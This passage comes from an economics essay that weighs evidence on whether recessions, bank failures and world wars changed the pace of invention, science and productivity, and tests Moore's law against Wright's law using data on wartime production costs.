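The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that independent inventors in one county filed 100 patents a year before the crisis and 60 a year after its banks failed, while those in a county with sound banks went from 100 to 85. The national slump presumably reduced patenting by 15 a year in both counties, so the bank failures reduced it by another 25 in the first. This only works if patenting would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both counties. Babina and colleagues found that patenting had followed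 similar trends in hard-hit and less affected counties before the crisis. They also got consistent results when they looked at distress caused by shocks to commodity prices.

They found that patenting by independent inventors fell suddenly and stayed low in every major class of technology. Yet they detected no change in the total number of later citations to patents from these areas. Many inventors joined companies, where over the long run they produced more influential patents. A later version, *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (2022), adds that young and inexperienced independent inventors cut back most, and that the lost patents were more often of low quality. Patenting by large firms rose, and young and inexperienced inventors accounted for much of the increase.

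The number of patents can fall steeply while total citations barely change. For example, if 20 of 100 patents receive ten citations each and the other 80 receive one each, there are 280 citations in total. If the crisis eliminates 30 of the less-cited patents, the number of patents falls by 30 percent but citations fall by only 11 percent. Three more highly cited patents from company laboratories would replace the lost citations.

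Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and finding no statistically detectable change doesn't rule out a modest loss. Comparisons between counties can also misstate the effect on national invention. If inventors leave hard-hit counties and continue their work in less affected ones, the comparison shows a large effect even though national invention hasn't fallen. It shows no effect if the slump cuts invention equally everywhere. These studies are therefore good evidence that credit affects who invents and where, but weaker evidence about the national rate of invention.

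Their findings are compatible with Field's. TFP measures what firms do with technology, and much of the technology they adopted in the 1930s had been invented earlier. If a bank failure in 1931 ended the career of someone whose invention would have raised productivity in 1950, the loss would not appear in the 1941 figures.

### Why companies cut research in ordinary recessions

Economic theory gives a good reason to expect more research in a slump. Research takes people away from producing and selling, which costs a company less when sales are poor. Suppose an engineer can earn a company $20,000 a month by keeping the production line running in a boom, but only $8,000 in a slump. If a month of her research is worth $12,000 in the long run, the company should keep her on the production line in the boom and move her to research in the slump. A recession would then reduce output but speed up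 invention, making up for slower invention during the boom.

Something like this happened on the railroads in the 1930s. But since the Second World War, American companies have generally spent more on research and development (R&D) in booms and less in recessions. According to National Science Foundation surveys, they spent about $291 billion on R&D in 2008 and about $279 billion in 2010, a fall of 4 percent before adjusting for inflation.

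Gadi Barlevy offered one explanation in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007). An inventor profits from an idea only until rivals copy it or build something better. Suppose a new product would earn $5 million a year in a boom and $3 million a year in a slump, and rivals will catch up after two years. Launching it in a boom brings in $10 million, while launching it in a slump brings in only $6 million. The company may therefore wait for a boom, even though research is cheaper in a slump. The rest of society benefits from the idea long after rivals catch up, so it would be better off if the company did the research during the slump. Barlevy concluded that this poor timing makes recessions more costly than they need to be.

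Another explanation is that companies run out of cash. Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested this in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), using data on French firms in the decade or so up to 2004. They identified firms that had trouble borrowing from records of missed payments to suppliers. Among firms without such trouble, R&D took a larger share of investment in bad years, as the theory predicts. Among firms with greater credit problems, it took a smaller share. This reversal appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security. For firms with credit problems, the share fell more in slumps than it rose in upturns, so they did not make up for the lost research later.

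This may also explain why the largest American companies kept hiring researchers during the Depression. Firms such as DuPont, AT&T and IBM had returned to profit well before the war and could pay for laboratories out of their own earnings, while an independent inventor whose bank had failed could not. This explanation is an inference from evidence on two countries, sixty years apart, but it fits both sets of findings better than the idea that the economy doesn't affect research.

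R&D statistics also miss many improvements made outside formal research. A railroad that found a way in 1932 to run the same trains with fewer engines would not have recorded the effort as research. A recession could therefore reduce formal research while pushing people to find better ways of doing their ordinary work, and the official figures would show only the drop in research.

Even if progress depends entirely on research spending, an ordinary recession would delay it by far too little to show on Jurvetson's chart. If spending stayed 10 percent below its usual path for three years, and yearly progress fell in proportion, the loss would be 10 percent of three years' progress, or about four months.

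### Does output snap back?

Kurzweil claims that the economy "snaps back" after a recession. Economists have tested for decades whether output catches up completely with its old path or only resumes its old growth rate at a permanently lower level.

If output returns to a fixed trend, it should usually grow faster than normal after years below that trend. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser looked for this pattern in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series* (1982), using fourteen long American series that ended in 1970. For thirteen of them, including output, they could not rule out that the series had no tendency to return to trend; the exception was the unemployment rate. Their result suggested that every recession might permanently change the path of the economy.

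"Could not rule out" is a weak finding, though. If output is 5 percent below trend and closes a tenth of the gap each year, it grows only half a percentage point faster than usual. When growth swings by several points from year to year, we need a very long record to distinguish such a slow recovery from no recovery at all.

In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989), Pierre Perron identified a different problem, which was that Nelson and Plosser had measured each series against one unbroken trend. Suppose output follows a line until 1929, drops suddenly, and then follows a lower parallel line. Even if it returns quickly to the current line after every small recession, it will seem to drift far away for decades when measured against a single line through the whole period. When Perron allowed for one break in the trend, in 1929 for the long series and in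 1973 for post-war output, he found that ordinary disturbances faded in most series.

Perron's result supports Kurzweil's view of ordinary recessions but counts against his view of the Depression, because the method treats 1929 as a lasting change. Perron also chose the break dates knowing what had happened. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews (1992) instead estimated the date from the data and found weaker evidence of a return to trend for many of the series, although the evidence for output held up. However, American output per person has stayed close to a growth path of about 2 percent a year for a very long time, which is hard to reconcile with large permanent losses from every slump.

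The American record contains few severe crises, so Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena used data from 190 countries in *Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery* (2008). They estimated that a banking crisis lowers output by about 7.5 percent, and that countries regain less than one percentage point of the loss within ten years. Losses from currency crises were smaller but also lasted. They found a substantial rebound only after civil wars, when countries regained about half the initial loss. Some of the countries with banking crises had probably been growing unsustainably fast beforehand, in which case comparing their later output with the old trend overstates the loss. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that economies automatically return to where they would have been without a crisis.

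None of this shows that technology was lost, since having less capital and fewer people at work can also keep a country's output low. Most of the 190 countries also import most of their technology, so a crisis in one of them could do lasting harm there without affecting what inventors elsewhere produce. Kurzweil's claim about computing could therefore hold even if his claim about the economy is wrong.

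### The slowdown around 2008

The Great Recession of 2007–09 is the best-documented recent case. American output did not return to its earlier path, and productivity growth was poor for years afterwards, but the economist John Fernald found that the slowdown had started too early for the recession to have caused it. In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014), he used TFP figures corrected for how hard firms work their staff and machines, and showed that growth had already slowed by the mid-2000s, several years before the banks got into trouble.

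Fernald also found that the slowdown came mainly in industries that produced information technology or used a lot of it. It was not concentrated in housing and finance, or in the states with the wildest house prices, as it should have been if the bubble in those industries had caused it. He concluded that the decade from the mid-1990s had been exceptional, when businesses reorganized around computers and the internet, and that productivity growth had then returned to normal.

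A recession that began in December 2007 cannot have caused a slowdown that began around 2004, but Diego Anzoategui, Diego Comin, Mark Gertler and Joseba Martinez argued in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (2019) that it made the slowdown considerably worse. In their model, firms have to spend money both to invent technologies and to adopt them. When demand collapses, new methods become less profitable, so firms adopt them more slowly and measured productivity stays lower for years.

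Suppose that each year firms adopt a fifth of the useful inventions they are not yet using, so that an invention waits five years on average. If a slump permanently cuts this share to 15 percent, the average wait rises to nearly seven years. If the best available technology still improves by 2 percent a year, the level of technology in use ends up about 3 percent lower than it would have been, although tracking only the best machine of each year would show no change.

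Anzoategui and colleagues estimated that weaker adoption and research explain a significant part of the fall in productivity after the crisis. The size of that part depends on their model, which has to infer the amount of unused technology because nobody can observe it directly. They also studied how 26 production technologies spread through British and American industry after the Second World War, and found that firms adopted them faster in good times than in bad. This more direct evidence fits the model but gives little indication of how large the effect was in 2009.

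Fernald and Anzoategui's team can both be right if the early slowdown was unrelated to the recession and the recession then caused a further loss. Because of that early slowdown, comparing the weak 2010s with the unusually strong years around 2000 exaggerates the recession's damage.

Slower adoption is easier to make up for than cancelled research. A company that puts off buying a better machine in 2009 can still buy it, or an even better one, in 2012, and lose only the benefit of the years in between. If it closes a laboratory, every later project that would have built on the lab's work has to wait until someone else does that work. Kurzweil's "snap back" is therefore more plausible for technology that already exists than for technology that hasn't been invented.

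## Did the two world wars change the pace or only the direction?

The world wars changed the direction of research for decades. They also slowed scientific publishing while they lasted, though yearly output seems to have returned to roughly its prewar path within a few years of each war's end. It is much less clear whether the wars sped up or slowed technology as a whole, and the answer depends on how progress is measured.

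People who think war speeds up technology usually have spending in mind. Field cites the economist Vernon Ruttan, who argued in 2006 that without war nobody would pay for the research behind new general-purpose technologies such as the computer. Field disagrees and thinks the Second World War held back American productivity. War might also just shift research effort from one field to another, such as from dyes to radar. This must be partly true in the short run, because a country at war can't train many new physicists in time to use them.

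### Science divided in 1914

The First World War broke up an unusually international scientific community. Foreign journals arrived very late, and conferences either stopped or admitted scientists from only one side. After the armistice, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies. German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so the boycott cut the Allies off from a lot of good work.

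Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the First World War's damage to scientific exchange using papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 percent, relative to citations of research from home. Citations to enemy papers from before the war did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new papers, rather than that they had read them and refused to cite them.

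To find out whether this slowed research, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading foreign work, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on leading work from home, such as American biologists. The biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and coined fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The results held when the team left out chemists, many of whom were making weapons. The team also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found no sign that the scientists who relied on foreign research had died in unusual numbers.

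The 30 percent fall is relative to biologists, so it doesn't measure the fall in science as a whole. Like the comparison of counties with and without bank failures, it misses any harm that hit everyone equally. But it shows that political conditions reduced the output of particular groups of scientists, and part of the damage came from a boycott in peacetime. Iaria and colleagues also mention some gain for the winners. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that compulsory licensing of German patents after the war increased American patenting in the 1930s.

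### Did publication catch up?

Price gave two different accounts of what happened to science after the wars. The parallel curves he drew in 1951 suggest that after each war the running total of physics papers grew at its earlier rate but stayed behind the earlier trend. In 1965 he published a chart of the references in the scientific literature of 1961, sorted by the year of the cited work. Work from the war years was cited less than the trend would suggest, but work from a few years later was back on the trend.

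Griffith (1988), in *Derek Price's Puzzles*, found this recovery baffling. France, Britain and Germany, the world's leading scientific countries in 1914, had lost a large part of a generation of scientists. He expected growth to resume from a lower level, as it would if the losses were permanent. He was also puzzled that two such different wars had produced dips of nearly the same depth and length.

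Some of the neatness may come from Price's method. He judged by eye which curve fitted the data best, and a curve drawn through the points on both sides of a gap will tend to show a full recovery. Extending the pre-war trend forward without looking at the later data is a tougher test. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014) reports that van Raan found science had recovered to roughly the level predicted by extending the trend this way. The paper's own data, 756 million references in papers published between 1980 and 2012, show the same two dips. If scientists held back results during the Second World War and published them after 1945, this secrecy may have exaggerated both the dip and the recovery.

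Price's two pictures can both be right, because one shows a running total and the other shows yearly output. Suppose a war prevents 300 papers in a field that would otherwise have had 2,000 in total by the war's end. If the total normally doubles every ten years, the field is 2.3 years behind. If yearly output then returns immediately to its old path but nobody makes up the missing papers, the total ten years later is 3,700 instead of 4,000, and the delay has shrunk to 1.1 years. After twenty years it is about seven months. Price was writing in 1950, too soon to tell whether the delay would fade or be permanent.

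Studies disagree about when scientific growth sped up, so the dates don't settle whether war was the cause. Bornmann and Mutz found that growth in the references increased from slightly under 3 percent a year to about 8 percent some time between the wars, which would make the Second World War a temporary low point in a boom that had already begun. They warn that the 8 percent is too high, since scientists prefer to cite recent work. A later study, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), used publication counts from four databases instead. It found that growth increased in 1952 from 3.78 to 5.08 percent a year, which shortened the doubling time from about 19 years to 14. The Second World War can't have caused an increase that came before the war, but the spending on science that followed it might have caused one in 1952.

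The number of papers published is also a poor measure of technological progress. Price himself thought the wars had reduced scientific productivity but not technological productivity, according to the encyclopedia entry *Price, Derek John Desolla*. A physicist who spends four years building bomb fuses publishes nothing but may still advance technology.

### What American research money did

In the First World War, mobilization disrupted universities and firms by taking scientists out of their laboratories. From 1940, the American government instead contracted universities and companies to do military research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which later ran this work, existed only for the war.

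For *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat collected the records of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which cover 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

Gross and Sampat grouped American patents into clusters by field of technology and county, such as electrical devices in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They calculated what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 came from OSRD-funded research. Patenting in clusters with high and low shares had followed the same trend in the 1930s but diverged after the war. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20 percent more patents by 1960, relative to pre-war levels, and 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970, the most heavily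 funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding.

Surprisingly, five years of spending still mattered twenty-five years later. Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work drew in other firms and inventors, who then attracted more. Neither patents that built directly on OSRD inventions nor patents by the agency's former contractors explain the lasting effect, and it was about as large where the government funded little research after the war as where it funded a lot. In the places where the wartime work was done, the war had a growth effect that was still widening the gap with other places in 1970.

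OSRD may have chosen fields that were about to grow quickly anyway, most obviously electronics. Gross and Sampat reply that the agency chose projects for their immediate military use. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it considered rockets weapons for a later war. They also compared American patenting with patenting in Britain and France, where a worldwide electronics boom should have appeared too. After the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50 percent more than in those two countries, measured against fields without OSRD money. But Britain and France had suffered far more from the war, so OSRD funding may not account for the whole difference.

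None of this shows that the United States invented more in total. The gains were confined to the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and were mainly in electronics. Clusters with little OSRD funding declined after the war, perhaps because invention moved to those with more.

The international comparison can't settle whether the war changed the overall pace of invention, because it removes any general change in American patenting after the war. Suppose Americans file 100 patents a year on radar and 100 on door locks before the war, and foreign patenting stays flat in both. If radar patents rise to 300 and lock patents stay at 100, the total doubles. If radar patents rise to 150 and lock patents fall to 50, the total stays the same. Radar triples relative to locks in both cases, so the method gives the same result. The comparison is strong evidence that the war changed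 the direction of American invention, but weak evidence about the overall pace.

### How many years did radar gain?

Radar is good for estimating what the war added because it existed beforehand and OSRD spent heavily on it. A radar set sends out radio pulses and measures an object's distance by how long the echo takes to return. By 1939 Britain had a chain of radar stations along its coast, and Germany and the United States also had working sets.

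Most of these early sets used waves a metre or more long, which need large aerials. A dish one metre across can't focus waves that long into a useful beam, but it can focus ten-centimetre waves into a beam about seven degrees wide, narrow enough to pick out a single aircraft. Precise radar small enough to fit in an aircraft therefore needed microwaves, and nobody had a strong enough source. The magnetron, a vacuum tube that produces microwaves, dated from the 1920s but was too weak. In February 1940, two physicists working for the British navy at Birmingham University built a much more powerful version, and Britain gave it to the Americans that autumn.

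OSRD then set up two large laboratories in Middlesex County, one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop radar and one at Harvard to find ways of jamming it. Radar and similar devices made up 6.6 percent of OSRD's patents, compared with 0.2 percent of all American patents between 1933 and 1940. Communications patents in the county, which include microwave radar, rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level when it ended, and reached ten times that level by 1960. The skills and some of the people had stayed in the area after the war.

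An MIT publication of 1946, quoted by Gross and Sampat, claimed that five years of work had advanced radar by 25 years. This implies that without the war, the radar of 1945 would have arrived in about 1965. MIT was judging its own laboratory, and the claim seems too high. Several countries already had radar teams, the magnetron was nearly twenty years old, and airlines and shipping companies had good reasons to want small, precise sets. A reasonable guess is that the war brought radar forward by five to ten years. This assumes that peacetime work would have gone at between a half and a third of the wartime pace, so that five years of progress would have taken ten to fifteen. The pre-war pace is a poor guide to peacetime, because armed forces preparing for war were paying for most of the work.

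The research that this gain displaced is harder to see. Gross and Sampat note that OSRD was shorter of research talent than of money, and that academic physicists led most of its major programmes. Whatever those physicists would otherwise have discovered between 1940 and 1945 arrived later or came from someone else. The agency also backed failures, including an attempt to make penicillin synthetically, so anyone who adds up the years gained on radar and the atomic bomb is counting only its successes.

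### American factories in 1948

The Second World War's effect on technological progress looks worse in production than in patents. Wartime manufacturers cut the cost of each ship and aircraft as they built more of them, and Gordon concluded that what they learned raised productivity permanently, because "people do not forget". Field (2025) disagrees in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, arguing that most of the lessons were about making particular products, most of which the country stopped making when the war ended.

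Field calculates that total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. He compares 1941 with 1948 because both were close to peacetime years economically; only about 5 percent of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by December 1941. He estimates a much steeper fall of 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945 (Field 2023, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*). This wartime figure is less reliable because nobody knows what a bomber would have cost in an open market.

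The size of the decline to 1948 depends on whether Field counts government-owned plant and machinery. In 2018 he put the decline at only 0.55 percent a year, with manufacturing capital growing by 3.9 percent a year. He later added the government-owned plant and machinery, which raised capital growth to 6.75 percent. Capital has a weight of 0.3 in the calculation, so the extra 2.85 percentage points lower TFP growth by about 0.86 points, enough to account for the whole revision. If much of that plant was of little use in peacetime, measured TFP fell partly because the country had surplus wartime factories, and that part of the decline doesn't imply any loss of technical knowledge. But TFP declined even in the 2018 estimate, which left those factories out.

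Field attributes the decline to the upheaval in what factories made. Car production stopped, managers hoarded scarce materials, and production lines stood idle for lack of parts. Japan worsened the disruption by cutting off almost all natural rubber by April 1942, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. Shortages inspired inventions, but many were useless once the shortages ended. For instance, builders short of steel learned to hold up factory roofs with kiln-dried timber.

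Productivity did better outside manufacturing. Shops, railroads and utilities were short of new equipment during the war, and Field (2008), *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth*, finds that they contributed most to productivity growth between 1941 and 1948. But Field also finds that TFP in the private economy outside farming grew more slowly in those years than before or after.

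Field's estimate of how much the war reduced TFP depends on what would have happened without it. He assumes that manufacturing would have kept up its strong progress of the 1930s, which implies that the war left its TFP in 1948 about 27 percent lower than it would have been. But TFP growth in manufacturing had already slowed since the 1920s, and from 1949 to 1973 it averaged only 1.49 percent a year. If growth would have slowed to that rate in 1941 even without the war, the shortfall is about 18 percent. The slow growth after 1949 is also a problem for Gordon's view, since lasting wartime lessons should have made manufacturing do better than it had before the war.

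Field's result is compatible with Gross and Sampat's. The productivity figures for 1948 cover every factory in the country, most of which did no work related to radar. The electronics clusters began to grow quickly in the 1950s. A war can disrupt production for seven years and still give one industry a lead that helps it grow later.

### No peaceful 1940s to compare

The best comparisons in this literature are between people or places in the same war. Biochemists did worse than biologists, and Middlesex County did better than counties without laboratories. These comparisons work well for detecting changes of direction, but they miss any effect the war had on everyone, because it cancels out. Using neutral countries as a comparison doesn't solve this problem, because their scientists read the same journals and their firms bought machines from the countries at war.

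Any claim about the total therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened in peacetime, which is usually estimated by extending the pre-war trend. The trend in papers had been steady enough for this to be reasonable. There was no settled trend to extend for radar or for the cost of computing, which by Nordhaus's estimate began its long fall around 1944. Two wars are also very few cases, and governments treated scientists differently in each. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat caution against generalizing from the American effort to other settings.

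The strict version of the independence claim, that wars don't change the pace of research, is false for scientific papers. A weaker version, that worldwide output soon returns to its old path, fits the publication record fairly well. But the American government funded very little research outside agriculture before 1940 and a great deal after 1945. If science needed that money to return to its old path, the recovery depended on a political decision. The recovery after 1918 is better evidence for independence, because it came without a comparable rise in American federal funding and while the boycott was still dividing scientists.

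## Does technology improve with time or with effort and production?

Technology improves both with time and with production. American weapons production during the Second World War is probably the best natural experiment on the question, and there the passage of time and growing experience each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. But the half associated with time is weaker evidence than it seems that technological change is independent of economic and political conditions, because it includes the results of funded research.

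Researchers usually compare two simple laws. Under the general form of Moore's law, which extends the observation about chips to any technology, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright noticed in aircraft manufacturing in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that if Moore's law is right, progress depends on time and not on things people control, such as research budgets. Economists can therefore test whether technological change is independent of economic and political conditions by testing Moore's law. If Wright's law is right, a slump that cuts sales slows progress, and a war that multiplies orders speeds it up.

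### Two laws, one curve

Let C be the cost of one unit, t the number of years since some starting date, and Z cumulative production. C₀ and Z₀ are the values of C and Z at that date.

Moore's law: C = C₀ × e^(−μt)

Wright's law: C = C₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−w)

μ is the yearly rate at which cost falls, and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. If w is 0.32, doubling Z multiplies cost by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.8, a fall of about 20 percent.

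Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that nobody can tell these laws apart while production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, then Z = Z₀ × e^(rt), and solving for time gives t = ln(Z/Z₀)/r. Putting this into Moore's law gives:

C = C₀ × e^(−(μ/r) × ln(Z/Z₀)) = C₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−μ/r)

This is Wright's law with w equal to μ/r. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 41 years of data on solar panels, in which μ was 0.121 and r was 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, the same as the paper's direct estimate of w. The price fell by 11 percent a year and cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years, so the same data also fit a price fall of 23 percent per doubling.

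The laws make different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. The table shows a hypothetical product whose cumulative production doubles every two years until year 6. After that, the factory keeps making 4,000 units every two years.

| Year | Units made so far | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $80 | $80 |
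| 4 | 4,000 | $64 | $64 |
| 6 | 8,000 | $51 | $51 |
| 10 | 16,000 | $33 | $41 |
| 20 | 36,000 | $11 | $32 |

Someone with only the first six years of data could not tell which law was right, but the two forecasts for year 20 differ by a factor of three.

Computing has mostly been like those first six years. In the data that Lafond and Bailey's team used, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year over 38 years, while cumulative production grew by about 79 percent a year. The steady fall in cost could be explained equally well by the passage of time or by people buying vastly more chips.

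Booms and slumps in production help less than one might expect in separating the effect of production from the effect of time, because cumulative output smooths them out. Growth in the yearly output of primary aluminium typically differed from its average by about 26 percentage points, but growth in cumulative output differed by only about 4.

### Forecasting old prices

A more demanding test of a law is to forecast costs it was not fitted to. Nagy and Farmer's team collected data on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, each covering between 10 and 39 years. They fitted each law to the data up to some past date, used it to forecast the later costs, and measured the errors.

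Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind, and the difference between them over long periods was on the edge of statistical significance. A law based on each year's output alone, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short periods. The team also tried a formula from Nordhaus that combines Moore's and Wright's laws. It fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. One would expect both the good fit and the poor forecasts if the data could not separate the effect of time from the effect of experience.

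Lafond and Bailey's team repeated the exercise with 51 technologies, many of them also in the earlier test. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. The team also gave Wright's law the actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, whereas Moore's law needed only the date. Moore's law is therefore more convenient and about as accurate for a forecaster who expects past trends to continue.

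Both laws leave a lot of uncertainty. For solar panels, the team's formulas give a typical ten-year forecast error of a factor of about 1.9 with Moore's law and 1.8 with Wright's. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and Farmer's team forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, their range was 0.4 to 11 cents.

The errors can also be systematic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2024 review, describes a test on six energy technologies that compared expert opinion with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

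*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) presents a version of Moore's law in which each year's cost starts from the previous year's cost, falls by the usual percentage, and then moves up or down by a random amount. If a bad year leaves costs 10 percent too high, costs in every later year will also be 10 percent higher than they would have been, even though the average rate of progress depends only on time. The model predicted the size of forecast errors well across 53 technologies. This is some evidence that technologies don't automatically catch up after a setback, although the model doesn't identify what caused the shocks, and many of the data are prices, which can move for reasons unrelated to technology.

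Other tests have separated the two laws more sharply, but they disagree. According to Lafond and Bailey's team, Stephan Alberth found in 2008 that Wright's law forecast far better than a time trend. Christopher Magee and colleagues found in 2016 that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. This supports Moore's law, but patents are a different measure of experience from the number of units made.

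### When lower costs come first

Even a perfect correlation between production and cost would not show that production lowers cost, because people also buy more of something when it gets cheaper, which raises production (reverse causality).

Suppose a pump gets 5 percent cheaper every year only because steel and electric motors are improving, and its manufacturer learns nothing from making pumps. Customers buy 1 percent more pumps for each 1 percent fall in price, and rising incomes add another 5 percent to sales each year. Output then grows by about 10 percent a year, and cumulative production doubles about every seven years, during which the price falls by nearly 30 percent. An analyst who plotted price against cumulative production would conclude that each doubling cuts the price by nearly 30 percent, even though production experience has no effect on it. If a government relied on that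 conclusion and paid for a million extra pumps, the technology would not improve as a result.

Nordhaus argued in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014) that estimated learning rates, meaning the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production, are generally too high. He reasoned that the estimates attribute to experience some cost declines that would have happened anyway, and that those declines also increase sales, which makes production appear to reduce costs more than it does. Energy policy models use learning rates to identify which technologies deserve support, so an inflated rate can make a poor candidate look like a good one.

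Economists can try to separate the effects of time and experience by adding a time trend, a term that lets cost fall by a fixed percentage each month or year regardless of production. But when cumulative production grows smoothly, time and experience rise together, and a small change in the data or the method can shift most of the estimated effect from one to the other. In Nordhaus's data, some estimates of the effect of experience changed more than tenfold when he added a time trend. To separate the two effects, economists need a case in which orders jumped for reasons unrelated to cost and later fell again.

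### Orders set by the war

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American war production. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the fighting required. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In 1940, price was one of the government's twelve criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 there were only three criteria, and price was not among them: speed of delivery, saving the best factories for the most difficult products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

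This argument is strongest for broad categories of equipment, since an army that needs both tanks and ammunition can't replace one with the other just because the other has become cheaper. It is weaker for individual firms and products. A firm that performed well could expect more orders, and the government may have favoured the cheaper of two similar aircraft.

Orders also rose, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production did not follow an exponential curve. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September, and had cut production steeply by the following spring. The working hours needed per car kept falling after the peak. This suggests that the cars got cheaper to make because Ford had gained experience, and not only because it was making many at once.

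The team assembled three data sets. The first contains monthly figures for the labour needed to make 152 products, mostly aircraft, with some ships and 23 products from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products, from guns to aircraft, and comes partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. The table shows the average monthly fall in cost and how much of that fall the time trend explains.

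| Data | Monthly fall | Share explained by the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 products | 6.6% | 33% |
| Cost per unit, 523 products | 0.8% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.8% | 54% |

In the labour data, for example, cumulative production grew by about 20 percent a month, and each 1 percent of growth was associated with a fall of about 0.22 percent in labour per unit. Experience therefore accounts for about 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall, and the time trend for the other 2.2. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), gives the same overall result, that both mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

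The cost data also show the bias that Nordhaus described. A doubling of experience seems to cut unit costs by about 7 percent, but by only about 4 percent when the estimate includes a time trend.

The evidence is not equally good in all three data sets. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the original result. The team also had to estimate how much firms had made of each product before the war. For aircraft, they assumed that earlier output was a fifth of wartime output. Under other plausible assumptions, time often accounted for more of the improvement, but never more than about 70 percent.

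Labour per unit is a weaker measure than total cost because it also falls when a factory buys more machines. In one famous example, Leonard Rapping credited experience with the huge labour savings in building Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War. Peter Thompson later found better data on the shipyards' equipment and concluded that most of the savings came from additional capital.

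The even split also depends on how fast output was growing. In the data on 523 products, cumulative production grew by more than 7 percent a month, and the time trend cut costs by about 5 percent a year. If cumulative production had grown by only 10 percent a year, as it might in a mature peacetime industry, experience would have cut costs by about half a percent a year, and the time trend would have accounted for about nine-tenths of the fall. This assumes that the wartime trend would have continued in peacetime, which nobody knows. Still, the result partly supports both sides, because a large enough surge of orders speeds up progress a lot, while an ordinary change in sales might hardly matter.

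Most of these factories were also making fixed designs in large numbers, so the results show how quickly people learned to make a known product cheaply, not how quickly they invented better ones. The team found no consistent sign that a product got cheaper because the country was making more of everything else. That fits Field's view that wartime lessons were mostly about particular products.

### Aircraft plants under pressure

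*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found that American aircraft plants improved mainly when they had to, although experience is sometimes described as accumulating by itself.

He first showed that earlier studies of these plants suffered from reverse causality. Plants with more accumulated production had already been more productive in the twelve months before they gained the extra experience. The government probably gave more orders to the plants it expected to deliver.

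To get around this, Ilzetzki predicted each production line's orders from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. Military strategy largely determined whether the country needed bombers, fighters or transport planes. For example, demand for fighters surged in 1943 when it became clear that bombers needed escorts. A factory that already made fighters then got more orders for reasons largely unrelated to its own efficiency.

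His data cover 61 plants and 83 models of aircraft, and record the hours of work that went into the last plane each production line delivered each month. He found that total factor productivity rose by about a third of a percent for each 1 percent increase in demand. He measured output in aircraft rather than dollars, so higher prices could not produce this result, and he adjusted for how intensively the plants used their buildings.

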